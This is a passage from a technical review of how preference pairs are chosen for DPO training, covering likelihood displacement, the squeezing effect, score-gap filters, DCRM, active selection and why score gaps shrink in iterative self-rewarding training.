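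The most worrying case concerns safety. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses per unsafe prompt from models that already refused most such requests, then trained each model to prefer refusals. For over 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, so a reward model's scores determined the winner. DPO lowered the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma 2B from 80.5% to 54.8%, because training moved probability from refusals to responses that weren't refusals. Refusal rates rose when the team trained only on the 5% of pairs whose two responses were least similar.

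Displacement is most likely when the loser is nearly as good as the winner, since the two outputs will often take the same approach. Random losers also make it likely when the outputs in the pool are similar. Suppose a model refuses an unsafe prompt 80% of the time and the evaluator always ranks refusals higher. In a pool of ten, a random loser is another refusal about 78% of the time, but the worst output is a refusal only when all ten are, which happens 11% of the time. Pairing the best output with the worst is much safer in this case. However, a wide score gap does not always prevent displacement, since a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem can get opposite scores and still be almost the same text.

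### When the loser is already improbable

A different problem occurs when training lowers the probability of an output that the policy would hardly ever produce. Nearly every output, including good ones, becomes less likely, and the probability moves to whichever output was already the most likely. Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*.

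The cause is the softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores for each token into probabilities. Take only the downward half of a DPO update, with step size η, and suppose training can adjust each raw score z freely. Lowering the log-probability of a loser l changes the scores by

$$\Delta z_l = -\eta\,(1-\pi_l), \qquad \Delta z_i = \eta\,\pi_i \ \text{ for every other token } i$$

Tokens that are already probable get the largest boost. The table shows the effect of one step with η = 2 on four tokens, first with the least probable token as the loser and then with the most probable.

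| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 87.4% | 48.0% |
| B | 20% | 9.2% | 37.3% |
| C | 9% | 3.3% | 13.5% |
| D | 1% | 0.04% | 1.3% |

Token D had a probability of only 1%, yet pushing it down more than halved the probabilities of B and C, and the lost probability went to A. Pushing down A instead raised the probability of every other token.

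Ren and Sutherland found the same pattern in language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They ran DPO on pairs from existing datasets and tracked the probabilities of the winners, the losers, rephrased versions of both, and unrelated sentences. All of these tended to fall. But over eight passes through the data, the log-probability of the model's top choice of token at each position in the winning text rose from −113 to −63. Those top choices do not necessarily make a good answer, and they suggest that this rise is one reason why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training.

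The shrinking weight in the DPO loss should protect against this, but with a small beta the protection comes late. At beta = 0.01, which Xiao and colleagues used for three of their four models, the loser's log-probability has to fall by 200 before the weight drops to 0.12, if the winner's stays the same. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, attributes squeezing to such "easy negatives", whose gradient isn't small even though their loss already is.

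Losers from a fixed dataset or a different model are the riskiest, since the policy may never have been likely to write them. Losers saved from an earlier version of the policy can also become unlikely as the policy changes. Random losers from the current policy are the least risky, because the updates that lower their probability cancel out on average while the samples are fresh. After several passes over the same pairs, even a loser that was once typical becomes unlikely.

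It is less clear whether squeezing affects worst-of-pool losers. They come from the policy, but the lowest-scoring of 400 samples may contain some very unlikely tokens. If so, squeezing could help explain why best-versus-worst pairing works less well in large pools. This is conjecture, and nobody seems to have compared the log-probabilities of worst and random losers from the same pools.

Displacement and squeezing can occur together, and *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats them as two names for one phenomenon. Distinguishing them helps when choosing losers, because the remedies differ. Choosing a loser less similar to the winner reduces displacement, while choosing one that the model finds more probable reduces squeezing. An output from the very bottom of a large pool may therefore reduce displacement but increase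 squeezing.

Ren and Sutherland reduced squeezing without changing the pairs. They first fine-tuned the model on both the winners and the losers, so that the losers were no longer improbable, and then ran DPO as usual. Before DPO, this model did slightly worse than one fine-tuned on winners alone. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude.

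Other remedies change the loss. *Rethinking DPO* replaces the policy's probability for the loser with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's, so pushing the loser's probability towards zero soon does little to reduce the loss. For a single pair, the winner's probability cannot drop below a fixed fraction of its starting value as long as the loss keeps falling. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) also softens the push on the loser and reports less squeezing. But removing the push entirely could be a mistake. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the two halves of the DPO update and suggests that pushing losers down may be part of why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

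## Filtering and weighting pairs by their gap

After building pairs, a developer can drop some, weight others more heavily in the loss, or, where labels are expensive, choose which pairs to have labelled. The score gap is the obvious guide because it is already available once a reward model has scored the pool.

A wide gap mainly makes the label more reliable. Suppose, as before, that half the variance in the scores is error. If a developer draws two outputs at random and takes the higher-scoring one as the winner, the label is wrong 25% of the time. Dropping every pair with a gap below one standard deviation removes 52% of the pairs and cuts the error rate to 12%. Raising the minimum gap to two standard deviations leaves 16% of the pairs, and 4% of those are mislabelled. These figures assume that errors are small and independent. If the evaluator sometimes badly overrates an output, pairs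 containing those mistakes are more likely to pass the filter.

The score gap doesn't show how else the two texts differ, or whether the policy already ranks them correctly. It is therefore more useful for deciding which pairs to drop than for predicting which of the remaining pairs the model will learn most from. Some losses give wide-gap pairs more weight, which makes most sense when the scores are exact. Doubling a pair's weight has the same average effect on the gradient as drawing it twice as often, so results about sampling apply to weighting too.

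### The score gap relative to other differences

Huang and Goyal argue that a good pair has a large score gap and few other differences, because DPO can learn any consistent difference between winners and losers. Their Distance Calibrated Reward Margin (DCRM) divides one by the other:

$$\mathrm{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_w - r_l) - 0.5}{e + p + 1}$$

Here r_w and r_l are the scores of the winner and loser, e is the number of token edits between the texts, and p is the absolute difference in their reference-model log-probabilities. Suppose a winner scores 0.04 above one possible loser and 0.03 above another, and e + p is 500 for the first and 200 for the second. The DCRM values are about 0.00002 and 0.000037, so the rule selects the second loser, which has a score gap a quarter smaller but is much closer to the winner's text.

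The selection method, best-of-N², computes DCRM for every pair in the pool and keeps the pair with the highest value. The name comes from pools with N responses from each of two models, which give N × N candidate pairs.

Huang and Goyal tested DCRM on 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts with five responses per model, scored by ArmoRM. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval. The first figure in each cell is for training on the pair with the widest score gap, and the second is for training on the pair with the highest DCRM.

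| Source of responses | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 22.4% → 22.4% | 22.8% → 24.8% | 27.0% → 28.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 15.5% → 17.4% | 19.4% → 21.7% | 23.0% → 26.7% |
| Two other models | 16.2% → 16.8% | 21.7% → 24.5% | 24.4% → 26.1% |
| No preference training | 12.6% | 14.2% | 16.1% |

DCRM did at least as well in all nine comparisons, with an average gain of 1.8 points. The gain was only about 1 point when the policy itself generated the responses, as in on-policy training. Huang and Goyal suspect that Llama 2's responses to a prompt are so alike that the two responses in the widest-gap pair are already close to each other.

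The score gap matters most. Ignoring it and choosing the two closest responses lowered Llama 2's win rate to 14.8%. The value of each distance measure is less clear. Leaving out the edit distance raised the AlpacaEval result to 24.0% but lowered the win rate on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, from 16.1% to 14.6%.

Across the training sets, average DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the score gap alone. Pairs sampled from the policy tended to have both high DCRM and good results, so the source of the responses probably explains part of this correlation. The comparisons within a single pool are therefore better evidence.

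The formula also depends on the reward model's scale. ArmoRM's average gaps were between 0.01 and 0.04, where the sigmoid is almost a straight line. With a reward model that gives gaps of 5 and 10, the numerators would be 0.493 and 0.49995, so the choice of pairs under DCRM would depend almost entirely on how close the two responses are to each other. A developer would need to rescale such scores first.

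It is an open question whether training on pairs with high DCRM causes more likelihood displacement. DCRM favors pairs of similar texts, which might seem to make displacement more likely, but edit distance did not predict it in the tests by Razin and colleagues.

### Do wide gaps speed up training?

One argument for wide gaps is that they help DPO converge in fewer steps. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025) made an early version of this argument in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*. They analysed a policy with one adjustable number per output, exact gradients and rewards between 0 and 1, and measured error as the difference between a pair's true reward gap and its model margin. If training draws pairs uniformly, the error after T steps is at most 0.588^T. A mixed sampler, which adds pairs that tend to combine a high-reward output with a low-reward one, lowers the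 bound to 0.5^(2^T − 1). After five steps, the bound is about 0.07 with uniform sampling and less than one in a billion with the mixed sampler.

As the gap widens, the sigmoid flattens, so the same error in the model margin produces a weaker correction. The mixed sampler makes up for this by drawing wide-gap pairs more often. With rewards between 0 and 1, a pair with the widest possible gap should come up only 27% more often than a tie. When the gradients are noisy, the guarantee is weaker, and the error falls only to a level set by the noise.

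True rewards are normally unknown, so Shi and colleagues used the policy's own margins to guide a practical version. After three rounds on the Safe-RLHF dataset, the model trained this way won 80.7% of comparisons with the reference model. Ordinary DPO won 73.3%, and DPO on pairs sampled from the current policy won 78.3%, so on-policy sampling accounts for most of the improvement over ordinary DPO. On a second dataset, the advantage over on-policy DPO was 0.9 points, within the variation between runs. The same reward model labelled the pairs and picked the winners in these tests.

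Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, go further and recommend selecting pairs with wide gaps. Their theorem concerns pairs that have both a wide gap in true reward and a wide model margin. Suppose such pairs make up a fraction γ of all pairs, and the developer draws them μ times as often as uniform sampling would. One of the two terms in their bound on the gradient is then proportional to

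$$1 - \mu\gamma\,\big[1 - \sigma(m_0)\,\sigma(-m_0)\big]$$

where m₀ is the smallest model margin that counts as wide. With m₀ = 2 and γ = 20%, this factor is 0.82 under uniform sampling and 0.46 if the developer draws the wide-gap pairs three times as often. The theorem as printed restricts μ to values between 0 and 1, which would make these pairs rarer and the bound worse. It supports the recommendation only when μ is above 1.

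Even then, the theorem covers how soon the gradient becomes small, not how good the policy is at that point. The product σ(m₀)σ(−m₀) is the curvature of the DPO loss at the threshold, so the faster convergence comes from pairs whose loss is nearly linear. If the policy already ranks those pairs correctly, their gradients are also small, and training may settle quickly because the policy has little left to learn from them. Because every model margin starts at zero, no pair meets the theorem's second condition at the start of training, however wide its reward gap.

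### Why G-Zero drops the largest gaps

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) appear to do the opposite in *G-Zero*, discarding the half of their pairs with the largest gaps. G-Zero trains a model without an outside judge. One model, the Proposer, writes a question and a hint. The policy answers the question twice, with and without the hint, and the answer written with the hint becomes the winner.

The method measures how much the hint changes the probability of the answer written without it. For a question q, a hint h and an unassisted answer a of T tokens,

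$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t})\Big]$$

A δ of 0.05, typical of the pairs G-Zero keeps, means the hint makes each token about 5% less likely on average. Training rewards the Proposer for a large δ, which encourages hard questions and informative hints. The filter then keeps the pairs whose δ is in the lower half.

Huang and colleagues give several reasons for this filter. They argue that DPO learns little from pairs that are easy to tell apart, and that a winner far from the policy's usual answers can destabilise training. A very large δ may also mean that the hint simply contained the solution. They tested the filter on Qwen3 8B Base, with these results after one round:

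| Pairs kept, ranked by δ | AlpacaEval 2 | Instruction following | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 50% | 9.07 | 53.03 | 11.78 | 34.96 |
| Middle 60% | 9.07 | 51.82 | 12.54 | 34.40 |
| Highest 50% | 9.68 | 51.97 | 10.37 | 34.04 |
| All | 9.10 | 53.08 | 10.58 | 34.65 |
| No training | 8.94 | 52.78 | 8.81 | 33.95 |

The average covers seven scores, four of them for instruction following. Training on the lower half gave a higher average than training on the upper half, but only 0.31 points higher than training on all the pairs. The upper half gave the best chat score. Huang and colleagues describe the filter as the most balanced option they tried, not a clear winner. The results are weak evidence that models learn less from large-δ pairs, and they do not show that these pairs are harmful.

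They are also weak evidence about score gaps, because no evaluator scored the answers. A hint that changes an essay's format could produce a large δ without improving the essay, while a hint that corrects a sign in a calculation might barely change the probability of most tokens but turn a wrong answer into a right one. δ is more like the distances in the denominator of DCRM than the score gap in its numerator.

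The two positions are compatible. Su and colleagues' theorem bounds the speed of convergence using true reward and the model margin, while G-Zero's experiment sorts pairs by the effect of a hint and measures benchmark scores. A developer could therefore choose pairs with both a wide score gap and a small δ, and DCRM attempts something similar.

### Active selection against random selection

Some methods choose pairs before anyone has labelled them. They can't use the score gap, so they select pairs whose labels should be informative. Oh et al. tested one such method, active preference learning, in online DPO. It first picks the prompts on which the policy is least certain, measured by the average negative log-probability of its sampled answers. From those prompts it takes the pairs with the widest model margins, in either direction, and sends them to a judge. The baseline picked pairs at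 random with the same labelling budget at each step.

The models were Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each training set contained 10,000 examples, chosen to teach harmlessness, helpfulness or general instruction following. The judges ranged from a small DeBERTa model to GPT-5. The team measured the trained policy's win rate against the model before DPO. They also measured its accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to check whether training had damaged its general abilities.

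Active selection did not consistently improve win rates over random selection. For Qwen3 1.7B, both methods gave win rates between 50% and 60% with a strong reward model as judge, but active selection did worse than random with GPT-5 mini as judge. Random selection also did about as well as active selection when Qwen2.5 7B learned from three sizes of GPT-5. Each cycle of active selection took about 20 times as long as a cycle of random selection.

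Choosing pairs by model margin may be part of the reason. A margin of 2 means that the policy gives the higher-ranked output an 88% probability of winning. If that probability is accurate, the judge agrees 88% of the time, and the pair then gets a weight of only 0.12 in the DPO gradient. In the other 12% of cases, it gets a weight of 0.88. The average weight is 0.21, compared with 0.5 for a pair with a margin of zero. Picking the widest margins therefore helps only if the policy is often wrong about those pairs.

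Active selection's one clear advantage was stability. When Gemma 2B was trained for harmlessness with the DeBERTa judge, benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 12.4 points under random selection and 0.4 under active selection. With Beaver, a safety reward model, accuracy fell by 9.6 points under random selection and barely changed under active selection. The standard deviations under random selection were 14 to 16 points because only some runs collapsed. The difference between the two selection methods was much smaller for Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B.

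Win rates alone would not have shown these collapses. Some policies won over 90% of comparisons judged by DeBERTa but lost more than 10 points of benchmark accuracy.

### Pair selection as experiment design

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* approaches the same problem through experiment design, the branch of statistics concerned with which measurements to take on a limited budget. It assumes that people supply the labels and that their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. For n labelled pairs, it proves upper and lower bounds on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one. Apart from constants, both have the form

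$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma^{-1}\big)$$

The matrix Σ describes how strongly the selected pairs depend on each direction in which the model's parameters can move, and the matrix I describes how much each direction affects the policy's outputs. A good selection therefore concentrates comparisons on the directions that matter most for the final policy, while still covering every direction.

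Suppose, as a toy case, that the policy can change only in how direct and how detailed its answers are, and that each pair differs by one unit in just one of these. Directness has an importance of 9 in I, and detail has an importance of 1. If a fraction p of the pairs differ in directness, the trace is 9/p + 1/(1 − p). An even split gives 20, and the best split, with 75% of pairs on directness, gives 16, so perfect selection would need a fifth fewer labels than an even split. But if only 5% of randomly drawn pairs differed in directness, the trace would be 181, and random selection would need about 11 times as many labels as the best split.

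The criterion does not use the score gap. In the simplest version, with a linear model, a pair's contribution depends on the difference between the features of its two answers, and doubling that difference quadruples the contribution. This is nearly the reverse of DCRM, which penalises differences between texts. They disagree because the design theory assumes that the model can represent the true reward and that enough labels will reveal which features matter, while DCRM is meant for real training sets, where an irrelevant feature may happen to be more common in winning answers.

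The ideal design depends on the parameters of the best policy, which nobody knows in advance, so the practical version uses the reference model's parameters. In synthetic tests, this substitute did nearly as well as the ideal. Uniform selection needed more labels. Drawing outputs in proportion to their probability under the reference model did worst, because it kept comparing the same few likely outputs. Randomly pairing a policy's own samples also draws outputs in proportion to their probability, so it can be a poor choice when the policy puts most of its probability on a few outputs.

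The language-model tests used the reference model's hidden states as features. In one test, GPT-2 Large learned to write positive film reviews from 175 labelled pairs. In the first version of this test, the design selected 175 of 1,000 prompts, each with two responses. In the second, it selected one of the 28 possible pairs from eight responses to each of 175 prompts. Both versions achieved higher reward at the same distance from the reference model, over 30 runs of the first and 80 of the second.

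In the other test, Pythia 2.8B was trained on 80,400 or 96,480 of the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. At every sampling temperature, GPT-4.1 preferred the results of designed selection to those of a baseline that used the first n pairs in the dataset. Those pairs may not be a random sample if the order of the file has any pattern. The GPT-2 comparison of response pairs avoids this problem, since the first two of eight independent samples are equivalent to a random pair.

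### When selection should beat chance

Informed selection can help most when useful comparisons are rare in a random sample. This is the 5% case in the toy example, and a real equivalent might be a dangerous answer that the policy gives once in fifty attempts. Selection can also help when the pool contains many near-duplicates, since comparing two almost identical answers provides little information.

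It is also worthwhile only if labels are expensive. Suppose a method takes 20.2 times as long per cycle as random selection, as Oh and colleagues measured, and saves a fifth of the labels. Labelling would have to cost about 76 times as much as the rest of a random cycle before the method saved money. If the method halved the number of labels, labelling would have to cost about 18 times as much. Human experts may well be that expensive, but an automatic judge usually isn't, and a developer who uses one can label more random pairs instead. A minimum score gap avoids this overhead because it uses scores the developer already has.

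Selecting pairs may help little when the model is already strong, even if labels are expensive. Oh and colleagues suggest that such a model already has most of the abilities it needs, so preference training mainly adjusts its style. If so, almost any reasonable pair carries some of the right signal, and random samples from the policy cover the relevant differences well. In the toy example, random selection would then be close to the best split, where even a perfect method can save only a few labels.

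The results fit this explanation, since designed selection helped GPT-2 Large and Pythia 2.8B, both older models, while active selection did little for newer ones. But the two studies also used different selection rules, and Oh and colleagues tested only one active method and no model above 7 billion parameters. Running the experiment-design method on a recent model, with truly random pairs as the baseline, would better test whether model strength is what matters.

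## Why the score gap shrinks over training, and whether it matters

In iterative training, winners and losers usually become harder to tell apart. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) followed Llama 3.1 8B through four rounds in which the model scored its own outputs. The gap between winners' and losers' scores shrank ninefold, but the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose in every round, from 10.99% after the first to 19.69% after the fourth. That looks more like slower progress than the collapse of training that the team's theory predicts.

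### Where the gap goes

The simplest cause is that weak outputs become rarer. Suppose a program checks ten answers per prompt. If the model is correct 50% of the time, each set of ten answers gives 22.5 correct-versus-incorrect pairs on average. At 90% accuracy the average is 8.1 pairs, and 35% of sets contain no incorrect answer. At 99% the average is 0.9 pairs, and 90% of sets yield no pairs.

The spread among the remaining outputs can also fall. Suppose a policy has normally distributed scores and learns to perfectly imitate winners from the top three of ten outputs. Its average score rises by 1.07 standard deviations, but its spread drops to 0.61 of what it was, so the top-3-versus-random gap shrinks from 1.52 to about 0.9 in the next round. But a policy can improve without losing spread: with normally distributed scores, the RLHF optimum (the reference model times exp(r/beta)) has a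 higher average than the reference model and the same spread.

Most scoring scales have a maximum, though, and scores bunch up as they approach it. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a model that judged its own responses on a five-point scale. Many responses tied, and scores moved closer to the maximum as training went on. The model also became a more generous judge, and its average score for a fixed set of responses rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 after two rounds of training. Suppose each of seven responses independently has a 70% chance of scoring 5 and otherwise scores 4. All seven then tie on 8% of prompts. If the chance of a 5 rises to 95%, they tie on 70% of prompts.

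Finally, the outputs become more alike. In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that the average similarity between winner and loser was 0.86 in self-generated pairs from Mistral 7B and 0.64 in UltraFeedback pairs, whose responses come from several models. Because this compares two sources of data, it doesn't show that similarity rises over training, but Wang, Wang and colleagues found that the internal representations of winners and losers also converged from round to round.

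### More ties and more wrong labels

If the evaluator were exact, dividing every score by nine would not change which pairs are picked, because the top-3 versus random method uses only the ranking. A narrow gap does harm when it is small compared with the evaluator's errors or too small to show up on the evaluator's scale.

In the regular pool of ten, the mean gap for top-3 versus random is 1.52 times the spread of true quality. Suppose a judge adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3 to each score. The error in the difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2 = 0.42. For a pair at the mean gap, this gives:

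| Spread of true quality | Gap | Chance that the judge reverses the order |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.52 | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 3.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 24% |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 36% |

Averaged over all 21 possible pairs, the error rate is 2.4% at a spread of 1 and 25% at a spread of 0.2. The 2.4% is much higher than 0.02% because almost all the early errors come from close pairs near the cut-off. When a quarter of the labels are wrong, they roughly cancel another quarter that are right, which leaves about half of the signal.

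The judge's own scores hide much of this decline, because the rule favours winners that the judge scored too high and losers that it scored too low. As the spread falls from 1 to 0.2, the measured gap falls from 1.59 to 0.55. The difference in true quality between the selected outputs falls from 1.46 to 0.17, or 8.6-fold, although the spread has fallen only fivefold. GPT-4o mini measured the gap that fell ninefold, but the model in training had chosen the pairs using its own scores. Narrower pools and less reliable ranking by that model could each explain part of the ninefold fall.

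Real evaluators have trouble detecting small differences. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) estimates how each reasoning step changes the chance of a correct answer by sampling 16 continuations from before the step and 16 from after it. Only 2.3% to 24.0% of the differences were large enough to distinguish from noise. Near a success rate of 50%, the success rates of two steps must differ by about 35 percentage points to be distinguishable with 16 continuations each.

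If the 0.3 in the example came from a preference for long answers rather than from chance, length would explain 8% of the variation in scores at a spread of 1 and 69% at a spread of 0.2. When Shen and colleagues replaced UltraFeedback's responses with self-generated ones, the trained model's average answer grew from 1,623 to 2,198 characters, and repeated rounds made the growth worse. They attribute the growth partly to DPO having to separate nearly identical texts. A judge that slightly favors long answers could produce the same pattern.

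Wrong labels can also affect later training rounds. *TPMM-DPO* points out that when each round's policy becomes the next round's reference model, any bias the policy has learned enters the next objective and may grow.

### What happens to the gradient

A pair's weight in the DPO loss depends on the model margin, so a small score gap does not by itself reduce the weight. Wang, Wang and colleagues observe that as winners and losers converge, the margin tends to zero and the weight to 0.5, but in their setup every pair already has those values at the start of a round.

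Later in the round, pairs with wide gaps may even lose weight first. *PairIT* (2026), a paper on molecule design, derives the bound

$$\lVert\nabla L\rVert \le 2M\beta\,e^{-m}$$

where m is the model margin and M limits the gradient of a single log-probability. If the margin grows at least in proportion to the score gap, this limit falls exponentially as the gap widens. The assumption is doubtful for language models, where score gaps and model margins correlate only weakly.

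Similarity between the texts affects a different part of the gradient, the difference between the winner's and the loser's contributions. Wang, Wang and colleagues prove that

$$\lVert\nabla\log\pi(y_w|x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l|x)\rVert \le C\,\lVert h_w-h_l\rVert$$

where h_w and h_l are the model's internal representations of the winner and the loser. If the representations converge while C stays bounded, the two contributions cancel and the update vanishes.

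The theorem assumes that each text has exactly one representation and that the gradient varies smoothly with that representation. The proof also treats the mapping from text to representation as fixed, although training changes it. C is finite for any one pair, but the proof allows it to grow between rounds. The bound also applies to similarity rather than scores, and similar texts need not have similar scores.

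A smaller gradient can be just as useful. When the winning and losing texts share most of their wording, much of the gradient that cancels is irrelevant, and what remains may reflect the differences that make the winner better. Optimisers such as AdamW also adjust for the size of the gradient, so shrinking it uniformly hardly changes their steps. A smaller gradient is a problem when the useful part shrinks faster than the noise from wrong labels and accidental differences.

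*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives some evidence that pairs of similar answers can work. Its method for mathematical reasoning refines and filters answers to build pairs with an average similarity of about 0.95, higher than for pairs drawn from pools of 16. The paper concludes that clean labels matter more in iterative training than the number of samples. Pairs of similar answers still risk the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues describe.

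### Losers from the past, winners from the next model

Wang, Wang and colleagues propose Temporal Self-Rewarding, which keeps the gap wide by taking the chosen and rejected responses in each pair from different stages of training. The method starts from a model fine-tuned on example conversations and examples of judging.

In each round, the current model and this initial model each write seven responses to every prompt. The current model scores all fourteen. Its own highest-scoring response becomes the winner, and the lowest-scoring of the fourteen becomes the loser. A DPO run on these pairs produces a temporary model, which stands in for the next generation.

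The temporary model then writes seven more responses per prompt, and the current model scores those too. If the best one scores higher than the existing winner, it becomes the new winner. The losers stay the same. The current model, not the temporary one, then trains on the improved pairs. Each round takes two DPO runs, so the team compared two rounds of this method with four of ordinary self-rewarding. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3.1 8B, which started at 5.96%.

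| Round | Ordinary self-rewarding | Old losers only | Old losers and next-model winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.99% | 11.61% | 19.07% |
| 2 | 15.71% | 19.69% | 29.44% |
| 3 | 17.08% | 27.20% | – |
| 4 | 19.69% | 29.06% | – |

Old losers account for nearly all of the final improvement. Adding winners from the temporary model halves the number of rounds but not the number of training runs, and raises the result by only 0.38 points. After correction for answer length, the final result is 19.92% with neither change, 25.73% with old losers alone and 27.94% with both, so the winners contribute somewhat more on that measure.

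In the first round, the initial model is also the current model, so the "old losers" are the worst of fourteen responses instead of seven, and using them made almost no difference. They began to help as the current model moved away from the initial one, which fits the team's explanation.

However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the gap's size. Old losers also come from a different model, resemble the winners less and, in this method, are the worst of a larger set. The policy may have learned to avoid patterns common in the initial model's responses, regardless of how they scored. A cleaner test would take every loser from the initial model and vary only the gap, for example by including some old responses that score as high as the current model's own losers. If those worked equally well, the source would matter more than the gap.

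The benefit also varied between models. The full method raised the final win rate from 18.14% to 35.90% for Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 32.91% to 33.66% for Llama 3.1 70B. On Llama 3.1 8B, adding a separate judge with 13 billion parameters raised ordinary self-rewarding to 28.94%, almost as high as using old losers did. But its length-corrected win rate was only 19.59%, so longer answers probably explain much of that rise.

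### When the winners are fixed

Pan and colleagues argue that a shrinking gap between winners and losers does little harm when good winners come from a fixed source and the policy generates new losers. The gap narrows as the losers improve, but training still works much like supervised fine-tuning on the winners.

A narrower gap means different things in the two settings. With fixed winners, the average update pulls the policy towards the winners' source and shrinks as the policy comes to match it, so a narrower gap shows how much the policy has already learned. In self-rewarding training, both outputs come from the policy, so the average update depends entirely on how the judge selects winners. If the judge chose at random, the update would average to zero however much the policy could still improve. Pan and colleagues note more generally that DPO has no signal when winners and losers have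 the same distribution.

Fixed winners also have to be good compared with the replies the policy can already write. In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested SPIN, which pairs fixed winners with losers from the policy. The winners were chatbot replies that had satisfied real users. Qwen2.5 7B's score on WildBench, a benchmark of difficult user requests, fell from 48.66 to 37.86 after two rounds of SPIN. The policy could probably already write better replies than the ones it was learning to imitate.

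### Remedies

DRIFT reverses this arrangement by using replies that users complained about as losers and one fresh, unscored sample from the current policy as the winner. In a five-round comparison on Qwen2.5 7B, SPIN and ordinary iterative DPO did best after the first round and then declined, while DRIFT rose to 52.47 in the fourth round and scored 51.22 in the fifth. With the 14-billion-parameter model and about 4,000 training examples, however, iterative DPO's AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 37.14% to 48.32% in the second round, overtaking DRIFT's 46.83%.

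Wang, Li and colleagues also prove that DRIFT's training signal does not vanish as long as some share of pairs keeps a substantial weight and a substantial difference between the gradients of its two responses. That result is about the average size of individual gradients, which can be large and still cancel out when added together. Their theorem about real improvement assumes that the update on the useful pairs already points, on average, towards higher true reward.

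It is unclear how old the losers should be. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) offers a loose analogy. It derives a reward by comparing a fine-tuned model with an earlier checkpoint of itself, and a checkpoint from about halfway through training worked best. Earlier checkpoints gave inflated, noisy rewards, and later ones were too similar to the final model. Very old losers also make the squeezing effect more likely.

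Developers can also create losers with a specific flaw. In *BideDPO*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) train an image generator on pairs in which the loser is designed to fail one requirement, such as matching the text prompt. They report steady gains over repeated rounds. This method works when the developer knows which failure to build in.

A larger pool widens the gap only slowly. Going from 10 samples to 64 raises the top-3-versus-random gap from 1.52 to about 2.1 standard deviations. At a spread of 0.2, the judge in the worked example would then reverse a typical pair 16% of the time instead of 24%. Scoring each of the original ten outputs six times and averaging the scores takes about as many judgments but cuts the error rate to 4%, provided the errors are independent. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* averages eleven judgments per response. More did not improve agreement with people,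 presumably because the remaining errors recur in every judgment.

Large pools also collect more correct answers that were reached through faulty reasoning. *Mining or Synthesis?* found that this problem grew as the model improved, and that larger pools moved the policy further from the reference model with diminishing gains in accuracy.

Harder prompts restore the spread in quality, but they make such false winners more common. Suppose that on each prompt, 1% of a model's answers reach the right result through bad reasoning. About 2% of the apparent winners are then flawed on a prompt that the model solves properly half the time, compared with half of them on a prompt that it solves properly 1% of the time.

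The evaluator also has to be able to judge the harder answers. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models check their own solutions to small Sudoku puzzles. Qwen2 7B solved only 2% of the puzzles, and keeping only the answers it approved did not raise its accuracy. The same filter raised the 72-billion-parameter version's accuracy from about 9% to 26%.

Stopping training requires nothing extra, but the model margin is a poor guide to when to stop. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compares 16 DPO configurations for agents that use software tools. In that comparison, the margin was less informative about checkpoint quality than whether the policy gave the winners a higher probability than the reference model did. Between rounds, a developer can stop when an independent evaluator no longer prefers the new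 policy's outputs.

### When a smaller gap means success

Song and colleagues measure how much filtering improves a model's answers by subtracting the accuracy of all the answers from the accuracy of those a verifier accepts. They call this difference the generation-verification gap. For Qwen 1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds of self-improvement on school mathematics. These models learned from accepted answers rather than from pairs, but the decline raises the same question of whether the policy has stopped making mistakes or the verifier can no longer find them.

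Their relative gap helps to answer it. For a single prompt with accuracy A before filtering and A′ after,

$$\text{relative gap} = \frac{A' - A}{1 - A}$$

A filter that raises accuracy from 60% to 70% removes 25% of the errors, so its relative gap is 25%. Raising accuracy from 96% to 97% gives the same relative gap, although the absolute gap is ten times smaller. That small absolute gap is mostly a sign of success. If the filter only raised accuracy from 60% to 61%, the relative gap would be 2.5%, and training would be stalling with most of the errors still in place. This happened with trivia questions, where Qwen2 72B answered 41% correctly but filtering added less than one point.

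A policy can also converge without becoming good. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse a model whose reward is its own log-probability and prove that the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially over the rounds. Their analysis counts a prompt as a failure if the model gives its most likely answer a probability of at most one half, so a model that confidently repeats a wrong answer does not count as failing.

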